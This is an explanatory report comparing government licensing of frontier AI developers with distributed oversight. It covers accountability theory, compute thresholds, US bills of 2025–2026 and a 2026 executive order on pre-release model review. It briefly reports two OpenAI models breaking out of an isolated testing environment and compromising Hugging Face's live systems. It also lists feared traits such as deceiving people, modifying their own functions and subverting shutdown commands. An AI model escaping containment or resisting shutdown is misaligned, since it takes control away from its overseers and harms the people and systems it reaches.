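# Licensing frontier AI developers or overseeing them from many sides: two approaches to accountability

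## Two ways to hold AI developers to account

Licensing and distributed oversight are two ways to hold the developers of the most capable AI systems to account. Under licensing, a company needs government permission to train or release such a system, and the government can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Under distributed oversight, researchers, auditors, civil society groups, employees, competitors, regulators and courts all monitor developers, and each has some power to hold them to account, but no single party decides who may build AI.

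Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it through an app or a paid connection. It can also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. The developer can change or switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. This is one reason some people want a decision before a model is released and do not trust a penalty afterwards.

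Frontier AI developers know much more about their models and practices than government or the public does. This difference is called the information gap. A developer has seen the training data, the failed safety tests and the internal arguments about whether to release a model, while an official or a journalist has mostly seen what the developer chose to publish. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warned of "a dangerous dynamic" in which legislators depend on the industry's own experts to learn about the industry's risks.

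### The four parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions, Bovens defined accountability in a way an observer can check, and more narrowly than everyday political talk, where it often means little more than decent behaviour. An official or organisation has to explain its conduct to somebody who can ask questions and judge the answers, and the judgment may have consequences. Grant and Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), put more weight on the standard, which requires both sides to recognise in advance what counts as acceptable conduct and who has the right to judge it. Together the two accounts give accountability four parts: someone obtains information about what the developer did, compares it with a standard, passes judgment, and imposes a consequence.

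Bovens insists on the last part because the possibility of a consequence, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from volunteering information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency alone as accountability. A developer that posts a long safety report on its website makes scrutiny possible, but no particular person has to read the report, question it or act on it.

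An invented developer, Larkfield, shows how the four parts can be held by one body or divided among many. Larkfield has trained a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Its own testers discover that the safeguards against criminal use fail in about one in twenty attempts. The company wants to release the model next month.

Suppose the law requires a licence for release. Larkfield applies and hands over its test results, and the licensing agency's staff run further tests. The agency has a published rule that safeguards may fail in no more than one attempt in a hundred. It finds that Larkfield's safeguards fail far more often, so it either refuses the licence until the company repairs them or permits release only to a short list of security firms. If the repaired safeguards later turn out to be weak, the agency can withdraw its permission, which means one body does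 all four jobs.

Suppose instead that no licence exists and Larkfield releases on schedule. A university team finds the failures within weeks, and an employee gives a reporter the internal figure. The nearest things to a standard are Larkfield's published promise to hold back a model with such weak safeguards and the ordinary legal duty of reasonable care. A large customer hires an auditor, who concludes that Larkfield broke its promise, and the customer cancels its contract. A consumer protection regulator opens a deception case. A hospital that lost its records to an attacker sues, and two years later a judge awards damages. Every part of accountability is present, but those who can punish Larkfield have to wait for people without that power to find the facts.

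A single agency can misread the tests, or it can fall to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Everyone else may then trust its approval and see no need to look for problems. With many overseers, the work can stop at any handover. The university team may publish a finding that no regulator has the authority to act on, or the hospital may never learn which model the attacker used. Still, divided accountability is an old practice and can work. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and national audit offices, which expose waste and mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, so they depend on parliament to take up their findings and put pressure on the minister.

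Grant and Keohane distinguish two answers to the question of who is entitled to judge someone with power: the people who entrusted them with it, or the people it affects. Licensing fits the first answer, since the state grants Larkfield permission and then checks how Larkfield uses it. Many of Larkfield's critics in the second story, such as the customer and the hospital, are entitled to judge because the model affected them. Supporters of each answer can object to the other, as when Grant and Keohane describe World Bank officials who see campaigning organisations as answerable to nobody, while the campaigners say the same about the Bank. A frontier developer could likewise say that the researchers and journalists who criticise it answer to nobody.

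The two approaches also differ in timing. For Grant and Keohane, accountability always operates after the fact, and a power to block an action in advance, such as a president's veto, is a "check". By their definitions, refusing Larkfield a licence is a check and withdrawing one is accountability. Bovens uses the term more loosely and counts blocking a decision among the possible consequences. Refusing a licence can stop a release before anyone suffers. A lawsuit can do so only indirectly, because a company that expects to pay may hold back. How well this deters Larkfield depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

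### Licence, registration, disclosure, audit and liability

A licence is permission that a developer needs to carry out a given activity lawfully. England required licences for alehouses from 1552 to curb disorder. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a commentary by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, distinguishes two elements of every licence, the exclusion of everyone who lacks it and the duties it places on its holder. Supporters of licensing AI are usually thinking of the duties, and opponents of the exclusion.

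Registration requires telling the government about a developer or a model, but does not require its permission. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the full study behind the Stanford brief, distinguishes registration from licensing by what officials do before the activity starts. A vaccine maker in the United States needs a license, so it must submit its trials and manufacturing details to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for approval, sometimes through an inspection, before it may sell a dose. Someone who agrees to act for a foreign government only has to register, by filing papers with the Justice Department within ten days. The filing lets officials keep watch without deciding whether the person deserves to do the work.

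Disclosure is a duty to make information available, normally to the public, whereas registration informs the government first. In an audit, an outside party assesses a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. Defining that standard is the hard part of an audit. Guha and colleagues recount that New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then twice delayed enforcing it because so many people asked what the audit had to contain.

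Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm, which a court decides after the harm has happened. Senator Lindsey Graham gave an example in May 2023, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, saying that if a ladder breaks, the buyer can sue its makers. He added that there are also standards for making ladders, and argued for a licensing agency in addition to the right to sue.

These tools cover different parts of accountability. Registration and disclosure only supply information. An audit adds a comparison with a standard and an opinion on the result, but leaves any consequences to its readers. Liability works well for judging conduct and imposing consequences, but it relies on an injured person to find the evidence, which the information gap makes difficult. A licensing agency with adequate powers and staff gathers the information, judges it and imposes the consequences.

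In practice the labels are misleading. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits, so Guha and colleagues class the scheme as one that works like licensing. They add that a disclosure rule can be so expensive to meet that it keeps most companies out, as a licence or a ban would. A rule can also be weaker than its label suggests. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database, yet a study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation, and officials avoided punishing anyone. A useful test is whether an official can refuse permission and whether the refusal stops the activity.

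Governments care about the label "licensing" for political reasons. A June 2026 US executive order invited developers to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly said that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. That wording does not rule out de facto licensing, in which developers wait for official approval even though no law requires it.

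### How the dispute began in 2023

The argument took its present form at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Senator Lindsey Graham observed that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that AI tools should need licences too. Senator John Kennedy later asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences and enforce safety standards, as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

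Altman's proposal was less clear-cut than its later reputation suggests. He also asked for independent audits, which belong as much to distributed oversight as to licensing. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him suggesting a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", but officials can refuse a licence, whereas registration only requires developers to give notice. The other witnesses disagreed with him on some points. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before any wide release and an agency able to recall products afterwards. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular high-risk uses, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American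 AI down.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and that models spread quickly through open release or theft. They concluded that governments needed safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what was being developed, and a way to enforce the standards. They thought licensing, the strictest of these measures, was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other measures looked inadequate, and was too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023.

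Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, answered them that same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, so the law should govern dangerous uses, require disclosure when AI controls sensitive infrastructure, and make those responsible liable. He also argued that licensing development would confine the strongest models to a few companies and let an undemocratic board decide who may build them.

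In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against OpenAI's proposal. They said that malicious developers would ignore the licensing requirement, that enforcing it would take ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres, and that it would meanwhile concentrate the industry. They preferred to have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations develop and evaluate advanced models, an early version of the case for distributed oversight. They also described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way.

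These positions differ on two points of fact, one of which is when the danger starts. Howard's claim that development alone cannot hurt anyone is true of a model that sits unused. Anderljung and colleagues reply that models do not sit unused before release, because developers try them out on small groups and use them inside the company, and thieves may steal them. Their argument is stronger here and supports some oversight before release, but it does not by itself show that the oversight has to be a licence.

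The other point is that training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they conclude that licensing could work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to build the same thing. Their figure is for a fixed level of performance, so a rule with a rising compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which it applies) could still cover the few companies at the frontier. But a dangerous capability remains dangerous as it becomes cheaper, so the rule would gradually stop covering the models it was written for. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. One of their stated assumptions is that training will stay expensive, and they say that if millions of actors could build such models, governments might do better to regulate use and prepare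 defences.

Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, be abused by governments, and lead to regulatory capture. Against these harms they propose competition enforcement, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, help with compliance costs for smaller organisations, and waiting periods before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw. Howard doubts that any fix would come in time, because the effects of such a law might be impossible to undo. Both sides therefore recognise the same dangers, but disagree partly over how large they are and whether a well-built agency could contain them. In 2023 neither side had a working AI licence to use as evidence. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned from aviation, banking and medicines, and Howard from the history of open-source software.

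## How a licence to build or release AI models would work

The United States has no law that requires a licence to train or release an AI model, so descriptions of how one would work come from proposals. These are research papers, a 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, and a group of bills introduced in Congress in 2025 and 2026. The proposals differ at nearly every step, beginning with what needs permission.

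### Licences for companies, training runs and releases

A frontier developer needs a large cluster of specialised chips, trains a model on it, and then deploys the model for others to use. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, shows how government could require a licence at each stage. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres it provides to OpenAI. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in an approved centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also allows for simpler schemes, in which one licence could cover everything from the start of development, or a developer could need a licence only for release but would have to show that it had trained the model safely.

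A licence can also apply to the company. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would partly work this way. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a laboratory would need credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to do any work on "advanced" AI. A company licence can keep out a developer with poor security or a record of broken promises. But it is a weak safeguard against a dangerous model from a respectable company, because officials grant it before they know what the company's next model can do.

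A licence for a training run can prevent harms that occur before release. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a newly trained model from a cluster with weak security. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated testing environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*). The unreleased model would not yet have needed a release licence, but a training licence with conditions on how the company isolates its test systems might have helped. However, developers apply for a training licence before the model exists, so officials have to judge a plan.

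By the time of release the model is finished, so testers can try to misuse it. This makes a release licence the best point to catch weak safeguards against criminals. For an open-weight model it is also the last point, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before a developer publishes the weights than before it releases a model through an app.

### What triggers the requirement

A licensing rule has to specify which models need permission, and a rule for training licences has to do so before anyone knows what the models can do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore aim at models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and suggest using a very large amount of training computation as a first way to identify them. Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of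 words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer of the previous section, plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, which brings extra duties but doesn't require developers to get permission. It is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations at which the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would start to apply. If Larkfield doubled both the parameters and the tokens, the total would rise fourfold to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just short of the bill's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement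 learning, two ways of training a model further, also count toward that threshold, so a modest amount of further training would then take Larkfield over it.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. The table shows what happens to a threshold of 10²⁶ if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year.

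| Years after the rule takes effect | Operations needed for a capability that first took 10²⁶ | Operations that a model just under the line would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |

After a little over two years, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need too few to reach even the European threshold. For the model that Larkfield is planning, this would take about ten months. After four years, a developer could stay under 10²⁶ operations and still match a model that would have taken 81 times as much computation when the rule began. These times depend heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The 44-fold fall in training costs that Narayanan and Kapoor cite took seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year,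 and at that rate a tenfold margin would last more than four years.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and some of their models will be harmless compared with the most advanced models of the time. The FRONTIER Act addresses only this problem. An official would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it, but the bill's text gives no power to lower it. If a dangerous capability became available at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring it under the rule. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, Wilkins reports, the head of the new department could define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as the technology changed. That would let the rule keep up, but it would leave one official to decide which companies need permission.

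Other triggers also have gaps. The FRONTIER Act adds financial tests, so its heavier duties fall only on a "large" developer, one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $3 billion but had no revenue would escape those duties, however capable its model was. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 to halt the construction of AI data centres relies partly on electricity use and covers some sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts, according to Gizmodo. Officials can use power consumption to find data centres, but they can learn little from it about the models inside. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would also have required a licence for face recognition and other "high risk" applications, according to a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

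The trigger could instead be the feared capability. Sen. Sanders's office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the version unveiled later that month as covering systems that exceed human ability. A ban on AI that matches people would take effect much earlier than a ban on AI that surpasses them. The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such definitions are closer to what people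 fear than a count of operations is. But officials can apply them only to a model that exists, so they suit decisions about release better than decisions about training.

### What the applicant submits and who tests the model

Most of the proposals would require evidence about the developer's security and about the model itself. For security, Smith would have developers train in secure facilities, limit access to the model, run programmes against insider threats and protect the parameters with hardware safeguards. Smith also wants developers to measure the model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, again before deployment and continuously afterwards. To get a release licence, they would also have to show that the model behaves safely and that they had dealt with the problems found in testing.

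Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, a developer would submit a plan before development and seek final approval before deployment to the public, according to Roll Call. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have required companies to test their models for potential harm before deployment and accept independent third-party audits.

If the developer runs the tests, the testers know the model best but also have the most to gain from a good result. Government testers don't have that conflict of interest, but they need expertise that Smith says the federal government lacks. He considers the Department of Commerce, which works on AI testing and export controls, and the Department of Energy, which has the national laboratories, powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets. Neither fits perfectly, and his third option is a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy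 for their September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would give the department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Under the FRONTIER Act, private bodies called independent verification organisations would test the largest developers. These bodies would need a licence, but the developers would not. Of all the bills, this one gives the most detailed account of how a licence connected with AI would work. An applicant would have to submit a plan that names its benchmarks and methods, explains how it would have developers correct faults, and lists its staff's qualifications. Before granting the licence, an official in the Department of Commerce would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan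 is adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

A licensed verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It would assess whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Each developer would hire its own verifier, however, and could favour a lenient one. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

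### Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal

A regulator could approve a model with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from unrestricted deployment to no deployment. They expect the decision will often fall between the two, with the model deployed after extra training that makes it more likely to decline risky requests. A regulator could also, for example, approve Larkfield's model only for customers whose identity Larkfield has checked.

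Licence conditions matter most for problems that testers miss, because a licence without continuing duties would reflect only what officials believed when the model was released. Smith thinks many models will probably show new capabilities and weaknesses after release, however well the developer tested them, so a licence could require the developer to monitor a model's inputs and outputs and report anything dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues would repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information appeared.

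The bills give officials different ways to check compliance. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, laboratories would have to give the new department full access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Sen. Sanders's office says that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. The FRONTIER Act relies more on requiring large developers to register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and report serious incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would see a lot but could "still only act on large events".

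Both sides need to know in advance the grounds for withdrawing a licence, and the FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers are again a useful example. A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose the licence if the models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of safety, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults in writing. A licence for developers could make a similar exception for companies that promptly report a problem, while punishing those that hide one.

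The FRONTIER Act's closest equivalent to suspension for developers is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court.

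### What the bills in Congress would require

Of the four bills below, only the Ban Superintelligence Act would require developers to get permission before they start building a model and again before they release it.

| Bill | Before training | Before release | Later stop or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No permission | Developer must take part in federal testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
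| FRONTIER Act (2026) | No permission | No permission, but a published report on the model's risks | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | No permission | No permission | Orders to slow or shut down a system |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (2026) | Permission, after an initial pause | Permission | Prison terms of up to 20 years and a ban from the industry |

The 2025 bill is the hardest to classify. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme before anyone used their models in interstate or foreign commerce, and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) treated this as a form of approval. The bill's text, which Congress.wiki reproduces, would require developers to take part and to hand over materials on request, which is a weaker duty than having to pass the tests. The Senate referred the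 bill to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, and it has not become law.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it (Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). General violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but Tom's Hardware points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, so an identical break-in would probably not trigger the emergency power. A kill switch also would not affect copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. In August,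 Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day the Kill Switch Act appeared, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that referral as the bill's latest action. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block is less demanding than a licence if developers may go ahead unless officials object. The voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order is weaker still.

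The Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House, has support from some employees of AI companies. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The November elections changed the first obstacle, Republican control, and Wilkins describes the bill as gaining support ahead of a Democratic majority, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. All four bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

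### The case for permission in advance

Supporters of a licence begin with harms that nobody can undo. A court can order Larkfield to pay a hospital for stolen records, but it cannot retrieve published model weights or bring back people killed by a weapon. Damages from a large enough disaster would also exceed what any company could pay. Smith argues that for such harms, a regime that makes sure developers build models safely may be more suitable than one that applies only after the damage, such as liability.

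A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough and can't go ahead if the evidence is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can be used unless the government intervenes, and the Secretary of Commerce bears the burden of justifying an emergency order at a hearing. Tests are often inconclusive, and the burden of proof then determines whether the model can be used. This matters more because developers know more about their models than the government does, and they have little reason to share that knowledge if unclear evidence allows a model to stay in use.

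The threat of losing its licence can also deter a company that a fine would not. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $365 million, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Losing permission to sell its main model would threaten most of that revenue. The threat is less convincing once hospitals and banks depend on the model, because withdrawing the licence would hurt them too. Officials could more easily suspend new releases or bar new customers.

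According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, based on the companies' own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is too sweeping, since many products reach the market without anyone's approval and their makers are liable for defects later. His argument fits medicines and aircraft better, where the public accepts delay because a mistake can kill many people. But delaying a useful product can also harm people. An AI model that helps programmers fix security flaws does no good while its approval is pending, and officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack it made possible than for attacks it would have prevented.

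### What approval needs in order to work

To approve a product, as agencies do with medicines, an agency needs a specific product and an accepted way to test it, and AI models fit both requirements badly. A vaccine is made in a particular way, so the agency can insist that the maker sells the version that was tested. The accepted way to find out whether a vaccine works is to give it to some people and not to others and compare the results.

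An AI model is hard to license because it keeps changing after approval. A developer may train it further, connect it to a web browser or let customers adapt it to their own data, and any of these changes can add abilities that testers never saw. Requiring a new licence for every change would halt development, but if changes were ignored, the licence would soon rest on outdated tests. The FRONTIER Act tries to identify the changes that matter. It counts a significant change in deployment, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature, as a "substantial modification" if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is close to circular, and the bill gives officials 180 days to write usable criteria. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their own definition of a frontier model is not precise enough for a regulation.

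Testing is a harder problem. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was "very much in its infancy" and that even leading developers found safety problems after deployment. With no agreed method, the FRONTIER Act would have each verifier propose its own benchmarks and promise to keep them up to date.

Some questions do have workable tests. In the Larkfield example, the rule is that safeguards may fail in no more than one attempt in a hundred. If the true rate were exactly one in a hundred, testers would see 300 attempts without a failure only about 5% of the time. So 300 clean attempts are good evidence that the safeguards meet the rule, and Larkfield's original rate of one failure in twenty would show up almost at once. But this holds only if the test attempts resemble those the model will face. Criminals look for a wording that works and then keep using it, so their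 attempts are not a random sample.

Nobody can run a trial of this kind for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of licensing. A vaccine trial can count the patients who fall ill, but testers of an AI model have to look for warning signs, such as whether the model can explain a step in making a weapon, and then estimate how much more likely an attack becomes. Two careful experts could draw estimates from the same results that differ a thousandfold, and the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk would then depend on whose estimate the official preferred. Approval is therefore best justified where an agency can check something specific, such as the security of the model's weights or its performance on a named dangerous task. The tests cannot support certifying a model as safe in general.

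### Whether a licence can be enforced

Narayanan and Kapoor object that even a well-designed licence is useless if the most dangerous developers ignore it. They add that catching offenders would require surveillance of data centres, which would take unprecedented international cooperation. Their example in 2023 was Falcon, then among the most capable open-weight language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost at less than $1 million, which thousands of organisations can afford.

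The reply is that training at the frontier takes far more hardware, which is hard to hide. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, so the Falcon run cannot have exceeded about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. The same 384 chips would need more than 26 years at full speed to reach that threshold. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 41,000 A100s, or many thousands of newer chips, which are several times faster. Few companies own such clusters. Many developers rent them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which could refuse customers without a licence.

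The United States already has some control over AI hardware because it requires licences to export advanced chips to China. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, considers whether officials could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to allocate scarce chips to companies that meet licensing requirements. It concludes that this would be unprecedented and is unlikely, and that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress, S. 5616, would have placed frontier models, chips and rented computing under a single AI Safety Review Office. The memorandum also notes that export rules generally do not apply to software that its makers have published, so they cannot be used against an open-weight model after its release.

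The market in December 2026 supports part of each argument. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Narayanan and Kapoor expected a licence to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few years at most. On present evidence, an American licence alone would delay it by less. If US officials blocked the release of a model with a dangerous capability, anyone might be able to download a Chinese model with the same capability within a year.

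But the developers closing the gap differ from the many hidden offenders that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Moonshot, for example, is a well-known company that publishes its work under its own name. An American licence does not apply to it, so it has no need to evade one. An agreement with China might change that, but closer monitoring of American data centres would not. The Ban Superintelligence Act would direct the new department to pursue international agreements. Casar described pushback, some of it from within the tech industry, that a compulsory pause at home should wait for such an agreement.

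Without one, the value of a licence depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A licence could still reduce the risk that an American company's own model is stolen or escapes control during testing, because that risk arises inside the company regardless of what Moonshot publishes. It could only delay criminals' access to a capable model. A delay of several months would be useful if software makers used it to repair the flaws that the model can find, but much less useful against a weapon for which no defence is close.

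## How the United States reviewed AI models before release in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government took a direct part in deciding when new AI models reached the public, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Within five weeks of an executive order in June, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third while the government tested it.

The concern behind this was hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a model helps both defenders and attackers, so it matters who gets it first. A bank or power company with a few weeks' head start can fix flaws in its software before criminals find them.

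### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials. Within the same 60 days, officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could submit models for review.

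Unlike a compute threshold, this one will not become outdated as training gets cheaper, but it concerns only hacking. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as a covered model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", whom it chooses with officials. If Larkfield, the invented developer, wanted its first partners to have a covered model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The order sets no date for the later public release, so the total wait can be longer than 30 days.

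Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement by this order anyway, since the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

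In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service wrote that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. By the time the analysis appeared on 9 July, events had already made it look less likely that major developers would decline.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

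On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

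At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that is suing for records of the reviews. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

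The government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely source. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. If this reading is right, officials imposed a literal licensing requirement after release.

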